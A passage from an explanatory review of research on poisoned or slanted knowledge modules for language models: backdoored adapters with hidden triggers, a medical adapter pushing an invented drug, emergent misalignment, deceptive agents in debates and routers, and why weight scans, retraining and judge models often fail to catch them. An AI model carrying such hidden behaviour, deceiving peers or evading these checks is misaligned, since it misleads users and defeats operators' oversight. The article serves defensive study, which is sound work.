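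A bigger gap between these experiments and real propaganda is that each set of documents gave a consistent account of one claim, while propaganda contains thousands of claims, some contradictory and many true. The researchers acknowledge that they studied isolated facts, not connected systems of belief or values.

### Training on slanted text

Work on partisan text began with much weaker models. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) has the same first author as Knowledge Card. In it, Feng, Park and colleagues gave two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, further training on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from news sites or Reddit. They then scored each model's reactions to 62 political statements on scales from −10 to 10.

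The models generally moved in the direction of their training text, but most of the shifts were small. The largest came from left-wing Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's score on social issues from 2.97 to −3.03. On average, Reddit text moved that score by 1.60 points and news text by only 0.64. When Feng, Park and colleagues used the slanted RoBERTa models to detect hate speech and misinformation, overall accuracy hardly changed. But the models' error rates differed across identity groups and partisan sources, which a tester who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed.

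Later studies got clearer results by training models on questions and answers. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes RightWingGPT, a version of GPT-3.5 trained on conservative magazines, book excerpts and machine-written right-wing answers. It moved to the right on all four of the study's political tests. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) trained three open models to adopt finer-grained positions between the progressive left and the conservative right. Prompts alone had only a slight effect. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reports political shifts from as few as two or three dozen training examples.

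The format of the training text may explain part of the difference. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compared conversations with documents, and its abstract reports that training on liberal and conservative conversations affected the model's results on a separate test for gender bias. Training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis changed the model's tone on direct questions, but not its behaviour in other tasks. Similarly, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in three model families, the versions without chat training gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, and a consistent partisan leaning appeared only after chat training.

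So slanted articles may have a narrower effect than the single false facts that Slocum and colleagues planted, possibly because a false fact has definite consequences that a later task can depend on, while a general dislike of factory farming may not change answers on other subjects. A card trained on slanted articles could still write slanted paragraphs about its own subject, which would be enough for many attackers.

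### Slant that spreads to other subjects

Training a model on questions and answers about one subject can slant its answers on others, even when each training answer is defensible. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, academic answers that leaned either right or left. The answers mentioned no parties or politicians, and all the training data passed OpenAI's moderation checks. Another copy of GPT-4.1 rated the political lean of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. On subjects other than economics, such as criminal justice and the environment, models trained on right-leaning answers moved an average of 0.19 to the right, and those trained on left-leaning answers moved an average of 0.17 to the left.

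More ordinary business material, just 62 questions on topics like pricing and investment, produced about three-quarters of these shifts. The models' scores on a standard mathematics test stayed within a percentage point of the original, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the change.

The effect was weaker in Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open Google model trained with LoRA, which moved by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. This setup is the closer match to a shared adapter. GPT-4.1 also moved only slightly on an outside set of opinion questions. The slant seems to spread, but its size depends heavily on the model and the test.

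Graham and colleagues also trained a model on 50 pieces of advice and marketing copy for food supplements. Research supported every claim and every dose was within the range that studies had used, but the claims were chosen to help sell the product. After this training, the model was less likely to push back when users described dangerous delusions, and its score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The vaccine text in the previous section was similarly selective, but here the selective writing also affected answers on other subjects.

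### When harmful training gives itself away

Researchers call a more extreme version of this spread emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

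One explanation is that bad training examples are evidence about the kind of author who would write them, and the model learns to write like that author in everything it writes. The same 2026 paper supports this. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity, already present before fine-tuning, that seemed to represent such a character. Blocking the pattern during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced such answers.

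Other harmful material has the same effect, including bad medical advice, which is a plausible subject for a malicious module. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%.

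A health module trained on dangerous advice may also give alarming answers about history or marriage, so a tester could detect the problem without knowing which medical claims are false. In Knowledge Card's bottom-up approach, every card generates text for every question, so an operator could read a health card's output on other subjects.

But a test that found nothing wrong would be weak evidence that a model behaves well. If a model misbehaved in 6% of its answers, a tester who asked ten questions would have about an even chance of seeing no bad answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment varies from question to question. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that two models with the same overall rate can also misbehave in different ways, so a test for one kind of bad behaviour may miss another.

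The broader misbehaviour also depends on the context in which the harmful material appears. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the misbehaviour disappeared. Disinformation written in the voice of a responsible expert might therefore cause less misbehaviour than openly malicious text, though the code experiment didn't test that.

The crudest modules are likely to show the clearest warning signs. Graham and colleagues trained one model on outright false advice about food safety. It went along with nearly every delusion users described, and its score on the mathematics test fell by 16 percentage points. A second model, trained on accurate advice rewritten in the style of a wellness magazine, kept its mathematical ability. Its score for pushing back against delusions fell only to 0.58, almost the same as the supplement model's.

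## What changes when the module is loaded into the model's weights?

When the module is an adapter, it supplies no paragraph for a factuality selector to score or for an operator to warn the model about. The answer is the first text anyone can check. Telling the model that someone has trained it on something false may not help either, as in the Kansas test.

### A correction that applies to every question

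The software computes an adapter's correction, $\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$, for every token of every conversation, whatever the subject. Only the input $x$ changes. Multiplying $x$ by $A$ reduces it to $r$ numbers, where $r$ is the adapter's rank, and multiplying those by $B$ expands them into a full-length list. A rank-8 adapter's correction at any one point in the model therefore depends on eight numbers computed from $x$.

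Training can leave those eight numbers close to zero when the user asks about Python and make them large when the user mentions a particular politician. The adapter then runs all the time but changes the answers on only one subject. Training meant to change answers on one subject can also change answers on others. Inspecting the file alone does not show which has happened.

Operators who have kept the adapter as a separate file can switch it off, ask the same question again and compare the answers. But a good module is also meant to change answers, so a difference doesn't show that the module is misleading until someone works out which answer is right.

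### A coding assistant with a grudge against Joe Biden

In their adapter study, Liu and colleagues started with two useful adapters for Llama-2-7B, a coding assistant and a maths problem solver. They made tampered versions of each. One version answered questions about Joe Biden negatively, and another worked the word "Amazon" into answers about OpenAI. GPT-3.5 then rated the answers about Biden from 0 to 100, where higher meant more positive.

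Answers about Biden scored 73.08 with the ordinary coding adapter and 29.74 with the tampered one. On a standard set of short programming tasks, Llama-2-7B scored 17.4% alone, 19.8% with the ordinary adapter and 22% with the tampered one, so anyone choosing between the adapters by their coding scores would have picked the tampered one. The results for the maths adapter were similar. Tampering lowered its score on Biden from 76.21 to 31.79, while its maths score fell by about one percentage point and stayed above the base model's.

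Liu and colleagues also loaded the adapters onto Llama-2-chat, a version of the same model with extra training in conversation and safety. The coding adapter no longer improved the model's coding, and even the ordinary version lowered the coding score slightly. The tampered version still reduced the rating on Biden from 72.51 to 58.71. A module can therefore pass on part of its slant to a mismatched model even when it fails at its advertised task.

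### Two adapters at once

People often load several adapters together, say one for coding and one for maths. One simple method adds up the thin matrices of the two adapters, which must have the same rank. Leaving out the constants, the combined correction is

$$(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2)=B_1A_1+B_2A_2+B_1A_2+B_2A_1$$

The terms $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$ are the two original corrections in full. The mixed terms are untrained by-products that may weaken or distort either adapter. Nothing in the sum cancels a malicious correction, though the other terms may partly mask its effect.

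Liu and colleagues tried this with one tampered adapter and one ordinary adapter of the other kind.

| | Coding adapter tampered | Maths adapter tampered |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on Biden, tampered adapter alone | 29.74 | 31.79 |
| Rating on Biden, with an ordinary adapter added | 60.00 | 45.38 |
| "Amazon" in answers about OpenAI, tampered adapter alone | 85% | 92.5% |
| "Amazon" in answers about OpenAI, with an ordinary adapter added | 55% | 80% |

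Two ordinary adapters combined gave a rating of 78.33. Measured against that rating, the added adapter undid roughly 60% of the shift on Biden in one case and 30% in the other. A user could not have predicted which. The combined models still beat the base model at both coding and maths.

Those results are for a model from 2023. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the latest version of the same paper, tests Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B and examines a different danger, in which attackers themselves add a purely malicious adapter to somebody else's good one and publish the result. A set phrase in the prompt triggered the hidden behaviour, which was an insult, a refusal or compliance with a harmful request.

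The simplest way of combining the two was unreliable. On Llama-3.1-8B, with adapters for common-sense reasoning, the hidden behaviour survived in 55% of triggered prompts on average. On Mistral-7B the same method cut the coding score from 34.3 to 3.0, and nobody would keep an adapter that bad. One of the more successful methods gave these results on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Advertised skill | Score of the original adapter | Score after tampering | Hidden behaviour when triggered |
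|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 87.5 | 84.7 | 96% |
| Medical exam questions | 65.0 | 62.5 | 98% |
| Imitating a television character | 26.8 | 26.2 | 96% |
| Coding | 43.7 | 34.0 | 99.6% |

Coding ability fell sharply, but the other skills declined only slightly. Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.4 on the common-sense questions without an adapter, so someone who installed the tampered adapter would see a 14-point gain and be pleased with it. The tampered adapter scored three points lower than the original, but a user would have to compare the two to notice, and someone who has downloaded one seldom has the other.

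Still, tampering does seem to make it harder to train a module that performs well. *JailbreakLoRA*, a study of adapters from sharing platforms, describes hidden behaviour and strong performance across several tasks as largely unrelated goals that tend to interfere with each other in training.

### A medical adapter that recommended an invented drug

Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *The Philosopher's Stone*, tested something closer to disinformation. They trained medical adapters for ChatGLM2-6B, a Chinese and English chat model, so that its answers would include "XYZ", a made-up product from a made-up company, when a prompt asked it to recommend an effective drug. The drug appeared in more than 92.5% of answers to those prompts and fewer than 1% of answers to other prompts.

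The figure of 92.5% comes from adapters that learned a fixed advertising sentence. When the researchers used a different wording of the advertisement in almost every training example, with the same amount of altered data, the adapter named the drug less than 20% of the time. An adapter learns a slogan much more easily than a varied message, at least from few examples. Propaganda is mostly varied, so the 92.5% figure is a poor guide to how well a module would learn it.

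Dong and colleagues also checked whether tampering made a model less truthful in general, using adapters for Meta's LLaMA models that slipped a phishing link into answers. On tests of misinformation, invented facts, flattery and resistance to false premises, the tampered models did about as well as the clean ones and occasionally better. Thirty volunteers who compared answers to ordinary requests rated the tampered models slightly higher for quality and could hardly tell which model had been altered. A model can therefore pass a general test of truthfulness and still give a false answer to the one request its maker cares about.

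The researchers tried three defences, none of them fully effective:

- They inspected the weights, looking for matrices with unusual singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix can stretch its input. The tampered adapters did cluster together, but so did clean adapters trained with the same settings.
- They had four language models write 600 test prompts. The defender in this test knew the kind of request that set off the behaviour but not the exact wording. Most of the tampered models gave themselves away on 1% of the prompts or fewer. The worst did so on 22 prompts, all written by the same language model and all phrased much like the real trigger.
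- They trained tampered adapters further on clean data, for up to twice as long as the original training. The hidden behaviour remained common.

The 22 successful prompts are the most encouraging of the three results, because a tester could use the near misses to search for better prompts. In tests by Liu and colleagues, however, an incomplete trigger set off the behaviour only about 4% of the time, so such a search would have little guidance. When they added a ready-made safety adapter, the hidden behaviour fell from 99.6% to 90.6% in the medical adapter and hardly at all in the coding one. The tampered models' text was not noticeably odd either. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the wording is, rose from 7.88 to 8.16 on average, too small a gap to flag any single answer.

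Liu and colleagues criticise *The Philosopher's Stone* for testing general knowledge instead of the skill people would download the adapter for. When they repeated one of its attacks on an adapter that imitates a television character, the imitation score fell from 26.8 to 6.1. The criticism is fair, though they concede that the older attack sometimes preserved the skill better than their own on Mistral-7B.

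### How much of this holds on newer models?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed this research in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* and repeated some of the best-known attacks on Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with one to four billion weights. Several attacks worked less well than originally reported. An attack that edits a few weights directly had worked almost perfectly on GPT-2, but on the newer models it succeeded between 11% and 40% of the time in three of six tests and almost never in the other three. Another test hid a malicious command in a model that operates a computer. Low-rank adapters could not plant the command effectively in models this small, so the researchers had to retrain all the weights.

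That retraining produced the kind of leak mentioned above. When half the training examples contained the malicious command, the three- and four-billion-weight models also issued it on 70% to 100% of requests without the trigger, so often that the behaviour would not stay hidden for long.

Retraining as a defence gave mixed results. Li and colleagues took five models that would answer harmful requests after a passage of Shakespeare and trained each to refuse such requests.

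| Model | Harmful answers with the trigger, before and after | Harmful answers without it, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-trained | 56% → 6% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 64% → 72% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-trained | 82% → 88% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 84% → 86% | 78% → 70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 96% → 100% | 10% → 100% |

Retraining almost eliminated the backdoor in one of the five models. The backdoor survived in the other four, and in the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, retraining also removed whatever caution the model had. An operator who retrains a suspect model as a precaution should test it again afterwards.

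The older papers are not a reliable guide to which attacks work today, but the threat remains. In the 2025 experiments, attacks succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B and, at a rate of about 97%, on Qwen2.5-14B. Scanners that examine adapter weights have improved since *The Philosopher's Stone*, but Li and colleagues report that one of the best detected none of the adapters from a later attack.

### When the subject is the trigger

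The backdoor experiments are hard to apply directly to an always-on slant because it needs no secret phrase. Li and colleagues distinguish behaviour that appears only under a particular condition from changes that affect many kinds of input without a trigger. They add that an attack can do both, and that the condition can be a whole topic. A slanted module fits both descriptions because its effect is limited to one subject but is present whenever someone asks about that subject.

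Two of their tests allow a rough comparison. Models trained to mention McDonald's in answers on any subject did so only 4% to 7.4% of the time. Models trained to insert a chosen line of code in answers about the programming language Python did so in 64% to 72% of those answers, even though altered examples made up a tenth as large a share of the training data as in the McDonald's test. They inserted the line in at most 1.5% of answers on comparison topics.

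A slanted module only has to be slanted about its own subject, so the Python test is a closer comparison than the McDonald's test, which required a model to bring up hamburgers in answers about anything. A module without a trigger is therefore not necessarily weak. The Python test still differs greatly from this case, though, because its target was one fixed line of code, the models were small, and the researchers changed all the weights instead of training an adapter.

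The same study also tried to make models negative about Joe Biden, but about 70% of the answers were positive and none were negative. The original version of that attack, on an older model, had produced negative answers 44.5% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that the unexpected result came from GPT-5.1, which both wrote the training examples and judged the answers. Liu and colleagues had also found GPT-3.5 reluctant to write very negative text. The experiment shows that training can change how a model treats one topic without affecting related topics, but an attacker cannot assume the change will be in the intended direction.

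The lesson from backdoors that applies best to slant is that ordinary benchmarks fail to detect it. A test misses a narrow change, with or without a trigger, if few of its questions cover the changed subject. A module on European history might give a false account of one war and lose only one mark in a general history exam, and it might lose none if it misleads only by its choice of true facts.

The 600 test prompts mostly failed because the tester had to guess a wording. Any relevant question brings out an always-on slant, but the slant is hard to recognise. A computer can search an answer for "XYZ", but a one-sided account of why a coalition collapsed contains no such string. Dong and colleagues expected that alert users would eventually report a model that kept producing the same strange sentence, and the operator could then unload the adapter. A slant that is worded differently each time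 would draw fewer complaints.

Results on whether planted content carries over to other languages are mixed, so they aren't reassuring either. Li and colleagues planted a phrase in English or Chinese and found that it never appeared in the other languages they tested, although earlier work on larger models had reported such transfer more than 90% of the time. The false facts that Slocum and colleagues planted in a much larger model did carry over to other languages. Model size may explain the difference, or facts may transfer between languages more readily than phrases.

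A slant might be easier to repair than a backdoor. General clean data probably fails to remove a backdoor because it rarely contains the trigger, and so rarely contradicts what the adapter learned. An operator who suspects a slant at least knows its subject. Liu and colleagues tested a defence that depends on knowing the subject. They trained a second adapter on ordinary answers about Biden and combined it with the tampered maths adapter. The rating rose from 31.79 to 47.95, a little over a third of the way back to normal. Doubling the amount of ordinary data raised it further but did not remove the slant. Ordinary answers about Biden were easy to find, but an operator who installed a module to fill a gap in the general model's knowledge would first have to find a trustworthy source on the same subject, and with that source might not have needed the module.

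## How much harm does one bad model do in a system of many?

Many systems now combine several models, and the honest ones will usually outnumber a bad one, so an operator who cannot check a module may hope that the others will correct it. In *Among Us*, Yang and colleagues added one malicious model to a group of five honest specialists to measure how much protection an honest majority gives.

The specialists were all copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and each copy had extra training on a different kind of material, such as mathematics, Python code or everyday conversation. The researchers made malicious versions of the same model in four ways:

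- They gave it a prompt that described a deceitful character and told it to answer wrongly from time to time.
- They steered it, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity at every layer while it ran. The pattern they chose makes a model invent facts.
- They fine-tuned it on wrong or harmful answers in one field, such as reasoning or coding.
- They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training favours the ones that score well. The scores came from a reward model, a program that rates answers, and the researchers reversed them so that bad answers earned more.

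### Four levels of cooperation

Yang and colleagues tried eight ways of combining models, two at each of four levels. At the loosest level, routing, only one model answers each question. One router was a language model, and the other was a graph neural network, which is designed for data about connections.

Models can also exchange text. In a debate, each model revises its answer over three rounds after reading the others' answers. In the feedback method, other models comment on one model's answer, and that model then rewrites it.

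Closer cooperation happens at every token. Each model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software combines the scores before it picks one. Logit averaging takes the mean. The contrastive method starts from the scores of the model with the best test results and pushes them away from those of the worst:

$$L = L_{\text{best}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{best}} - L_{\text{worst}})$$

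The researchers set $\lambda$, the strength of the push, to 0.2.

The closest way to combine several models is to merge their weights into one model. A greedy soup ranks the models by test results and adds them one at a time, keeping each only if it improves the merged model. DARE-TIES discards part of each model's weight changes and merges the rest.

The researchers scored every system on ten public test sets covering safety, reasoning, knowledge, coding and instruction following. The average drop in the table is the share of its original score that a system lost to the most damaging malicious model. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions when answering questions.

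| Method | Worst average drop | TruthfulQA, honest models only | TruthfulQA, worst score with one malicious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model router | 21.72% | 61.3% | 42.8% |
| Graph router | 34.99% | 56.9% | 37.4% |
| Debate | 4.79% | 67.6% | 52.8% |
| Feedback | 7.08% | 54.0% | 51.5% |
| Logit averaging | none | 58.2% | 60.3% |
| Contrastive method | not reported | 49.4% | 36.0% |
| Greedy soup | none | 68.2% | 67.7% |
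| DARE-TIES | 8.10% | 63.7% | 62.0% |

The average drops are the researchers' own figures. Plain averages of the published scores give slightly smaller losses for the two routers, about 19% and 33%.

Routers did worst because they send each question to a single model, so a malicious model writes the whole answer whenever it is chosen. The steered model scored under 3% on MMLU by itself, and adding it cut the language-model router's score from 61.3% to 43.4%. We would expect about that drop if the router had sent it three in ten questions.

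One of the paper's examples looks a lot like disinformation. The question was what percentage of Mexicans, as of 2017, reported paying a bribe for a public service in the previous year. Without a malicious model in the pool, the system correctly chose 51%. When the pool included a fine-tuned malicious model, the graph router picked it. That model answered 71%, credited the figure to a World Bank survey and added exact percentages for individual services.

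Debate had a much smaller average loss, but its score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell by nearly 15 points when a fine-tuned malicious model took part. Across all methods, the biggest losses were on CocoNot, which tests whether a model declines requests it should decline. Scores there fell by an average of 22.05%, compared with 11.15% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

The results were similar when the researchers replaced the five Qwen specialists with five different open models and tested the graph router and debate on GSM8K. A malicious model lowered the score in five of eight cases.

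### Why averaging and greedy merging held up

In logit averaging, each model contributes a small part of each token's score, so one bad model rarely changes which token is chosen when the others agree. Greedy merging still performed well because it drops any model that worsens the test results.

Yang and colleagues conclude that deeper cooperation is more robust, which is broadly right, with some exceptions. For example, the contrastive method's score on GSM8K fell from 56.5% to 22.0% when they added the model trained by reinforcement learning. The comparison also slightly favours the deeper methods, because they were tested only against the two kinds of malicious model whose weights had been changed, and not against steering, which harmed the routers most. Still, the reinforcement-trained model alone lowered the routers' performance by 12.29% on average, so most of the difference between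 levels is probably real. Deeper methods are also less practical, because they often need models that share a design or split text into tokens in the same way.

A capable slanted module could get past both robust methods. Greedy merging would keep it if it improved the test results. Averaging depends on the other models scoring the correct answer highly. If five models lack information about who won a recent election, their scores will be spread over many names, and one confident model could determine the answer.

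*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested a system that relied on its members for facts in this way. Six models read a story and argued for an answer to a question about it, and a seventh, which saw only their arguments, gave the final answer. When each reader had only part of the story, the system scored 92.8%, while the final model alone scored 37.9%. When the researchers told one reader to argue for a wrong answer and against the right one, the system's score fell to 44.3%.

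Removing the deceptive reader raised accuracy by 15 to 45 points, depending on the final model and the type of deception, even though the system also lost that reader's part of the story. This is a reason for operators to unload a suspect module and accept the gap in knowledge.

The system was much more robust when every reader had the whole story. With Llama-3.1-70B as the final model, one deceptive reader lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%. A reader that was told the wrong answer was correct, and argued for it, lowered accuracy only to 96.4%. The second reader is more like a module trained on false claims, and it did little harm when five other models had the facts.

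### Several malicious models

Harm grew quickly as Yang and colleagues added more malicious models to the graph router and debate systems. With five malicious models in the pool, performance fell by 88.0% on CocoNot, 58.9% on GSM8K and 51.5% on TruthfulQA.

The researchers also kept the size of the pool fixed and varied how much the malicious models differed from one another. To their surprise, the malicious models did more harm when they were similar. One likely reason is that the same error from several models looks like agreement, while different errors compete with each other. An organised group that publishes five modules with the same false account of a war may therefore do more harm than five unconnected liars. But the experiment covered only two methods and three test sets, and none of the malicious models promoted a particular story.

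*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that malicious models become more effective when they exchange information and adjust their tactics during a discussion. The makers of published modules can't direct them to do this after release, but they can train them all on the same story beforehand.

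Someone may be able to take over some systems simply by contributing many copies of one model. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) built systems from 61 models that academic laboratories had released. Many copies of one model, even one that was not malicious, could completely capture the methods that select a model for each question. Methods that integrate models more deeply were more resistant.

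This also makes it hard to guarantee that a system is safe as long as fewer than, say, a fifth of its members are malicious. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together*, a 2026 survey of security in multi-model systems, points out that such a guarantee means little unless the operator controls who can join.

### Peer voting and outside supervisors

Yang and colleagues tested defences only for routing and text exchange, using the steered and reinforcement-trained models as attackers. It is unknown how well a defence would work for the logit and merging methods.

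In one defence, the models vote on which members to exclude before a debate or a round of feedback. Routing involves no such discussion, so the language-model router instead chooses at random between its top two candidates, and the graph router moves to its second choice when its confidence in the first is low.

The other defence uses a supervisor, a model outside the group that scores each member's first answer and disables the lowest scorers. The researchers tried two supervisors, an ordinary copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct acting as a judge and the reward model whose reversed scores had trained one of the attackers. The reward model should be unusually good at catching that attacker, which was trained to produce the answers the reward model rates badly.

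Supervisors worked better than peer methods. With the steered model in the pool, peer selection raised the language-model router's MMLU score only from 43.4% to 47.9%, while the supervisors raised it to 62.4% and 61.6%, slightly above the original 61.3%. On a coding test, the same router scored lower with the random choice between two candidates than with no defence.

The paper gives two overall recovery rates, 95.31% in the abstract and 96.8% in the introduction. Yang and colleagues kept the abstract for the conference version in July 2026. The 96.8% figure covers the two supervisors. The peer methods recovered 4.5 points less, or about 92.3%. The 95.31% figure appears to include them as well, since the average of 96.8, 96.8 and 92.3 is 95.3.

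These recovery rates overstate how much of the harm the defences undid. A rate of 95% means that the defended system scored 95% as high as it did with only honest models. On CocoNot, for instance, the language-model router scored 56.8% with only honest models, 36.8% with the reinforcement-trained attacker and 54.1% when the reward model supervised, which gives a recovery rate of 95.24%. By the same measure, debate would have a rate of about 95% with no defence, because the worst attack lowered its score by only 4.79%.

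Safety recovered least, with an average of 89.2% on CocoNot and a worst case of about 75%. Factual accuracy is harder to judge because the defence experiments used five of the ten test sets and left out TruthfulQA, so the only evidence comes from MMLU.

In some cases the supervised systems did better than the original honest ones. The judge raised the feedback method's score on a coding test to 87.9%, from 64.3% with honest models alone, probably because it also disabled honest models that gave poor answers. Since this kind of supervisor filters out answers that look bad, it may miss a fluent answer with a political slant.

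### A module that is right about nearly everything

The malicious models in *Among Us* gave wrong or unsafe answers across whole fields, so few people would keep modules like these for long. On its own, the steered model got 1% of TruthfulQA right and solved no maths problems. The reinforcement-trained model scored 17.2% on TruthfulQA and failed every problem in one of the coding tests.

The fine-tuned malicious models were more plausible as products than the steered ones. They scored 60.4% on MMLU (ordinary Qwen scored 61.3%) but 45.9% on TruthfulQA (Qwen scored 58.0%). They also did less overall damage to the routers than steering. As in the research on emergent misalignment, training on bad answers in one field caused some harm in others, though usually less than in the field used for training.

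A disguised module needs to give far fewer false answers. If it answered ten of the 617 TruthfulQA questions in these experiments falsely, its score would fall by at most 1.6 points. Yang and colleagues measured harm as lost points, so by their measure such a module would be nearly harmless.

*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tested something closer to disinformation by checking whether planted claims turned up in the final answers. GPT-5 wrote false material based on real news articles. One participant in a discussion received this material and an opposing point of view, while the others, all running on GPT-4.1, each had true but incomplete evidence. The planted claims appeared in 58.9% of the final answers, and 37.4% of the honest participants repeated them in their conclusions. Only 12.6% of the discussions that picked up the false claims early had dropped them by the end.

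The discussions also lost true information. After three rounds, they retained 19.3% of the critical facts, compared with 46.5% without a malicious participant. These figures are much worse than the 4.79% drop for debate in *Among Us*, but the models, tasks and measures differ. A news summary can contain a planted claim and still be mostly right, whereas a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong.

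A model can have false information without intending to deceive. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave the false passages that had proved most misleading to one, two or all three of the models in a debate, and told none of them to mislead. With one misinformed model, the debate did no better than a majority vote among three models that never communicated. It seemed fairly robust because the other two models mostly outvoted the misinformed one, without changing its answer. On a test of moral judgement, debate scored 7 to 12 points lower than voting.

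The group adopted the misinformed model's answer more often when that model went last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it went first (at most 17%). Adding a model that listed unsupported claims before the vote never improved accuracy. A one-sentence warning that the supplied information might be unreliable raised voting accuracy by up to 18 points when all three models had been given the false passage, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true.

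Including a model from a different developer can reduce the harm a malicious model does to a group. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) ran maths debates between three copies of Llama-3.1-70B, one of which pushed wrong answers. When both honest copies started with the correct answer, at least one ended with a wrong answer 31% of the time. This rate fell to 6% when the researchers replaced one honest copy with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Part of the drop may be because gpt-oss-120b is better at maths.

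None of these experiments used a module trained to be accurate on everything except a few contested subjects. The results suggest, though, that the other models would do little to counter such a module's false claims where they lack the facts.

### Supervisors with shared blind spots

A supervisor can reject a false answer only if it has reason to doubt it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges mark wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. They were especially lenient with models from the same company or family. The judge in *Among Us* was the model from which the researchers had built the whole pool, so it probably had much the same blind spots as the models it supervised.

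A panel of several judges would seem to be the obvious remedy. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had to decide how two short texts relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

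$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. If their errors are uncorrelated, $\bar{\phi}$ is 0 and nine judges are worth nine independent votes. Kohli measured a $\bar{\phi}$ of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth only $9/(1+8\times0.391)=2.18$ votes. At that level of correlation, no panel of any size could be worth more than about 2.6 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and more sophisticated ways of weighting their votes barely helped.

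Those judges worked on everyday sentences. Their errors on contested politics could be more alike or less alike, but they would all lack the same facts about events after their training ended.

Even a supervisor with good judgement has trouble when slanted answers are rare. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested whether models can detect hidden agendas in other models' answers, including political manipulation and disinformation. The judges became unreliable when such answers were rare and the type of agenda was unknown, even though the agendas were fairly obvious and each appeared within a single answer. More capable models did not eliminate the problem. Suppose one answer in a thousand is slanted and the supervisor wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. Even if it catches every slanted answer, it will raise about ten false alarms for each one.

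## Do slanted AI answers change what people think?

A slanted answer does harm only if the reader believes it or acts on it. Several large experiments have measured how much AI models can shift people's opinions. None of the main ones used a knowledge module, and most used a model instructed to persuade, so their results may not fully apply to modules.

### Asking a biased model about an unfamiliar subject

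*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is one of the closest tests of this question. The researchers had 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, chat with GPT-3.5. A hidden instruction made the model liberal, conservative or neutral, and nobody told the participants it might be biased.

In one task, participants learned about obscure political topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end in divorce. Most used the model like a search engine, and about four in five first questions asked what the topic was. On topics that liberals usually support, both Democrats and Republicans who used the conservative model had roughly four times the odds of a larger move to the right as those who used the neutral model. The liberal model had no more effect than the neutral model on those topics, because the neutral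 model also moved people to the left.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services and could revise their budget after discussing it with the model. The table shows the average percentage-point change in each service's share of the budget when the model's bias opposed the participant's party.

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
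| Democrats with the conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Only four of these eight changes differed significantly from the changes among people who used the neutral model, but all eight went in the direction of the model's bias. The biased models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but differed in emphasis, with the conservative model focusing more on security and safety. A module trained on one-sided text would probably work similarly.

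When asked afterwards, 54% of the people who used a biased model recognised the bias, but recognising it made no significant difference to how much their opinions shifted. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people shifted less on the conservative topics, but elsewhere such knowledge helped little or not at all. These comparisons involved small groups, and the researchers measured opinions only straight after the conversation.

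### Models with instructions to persuade

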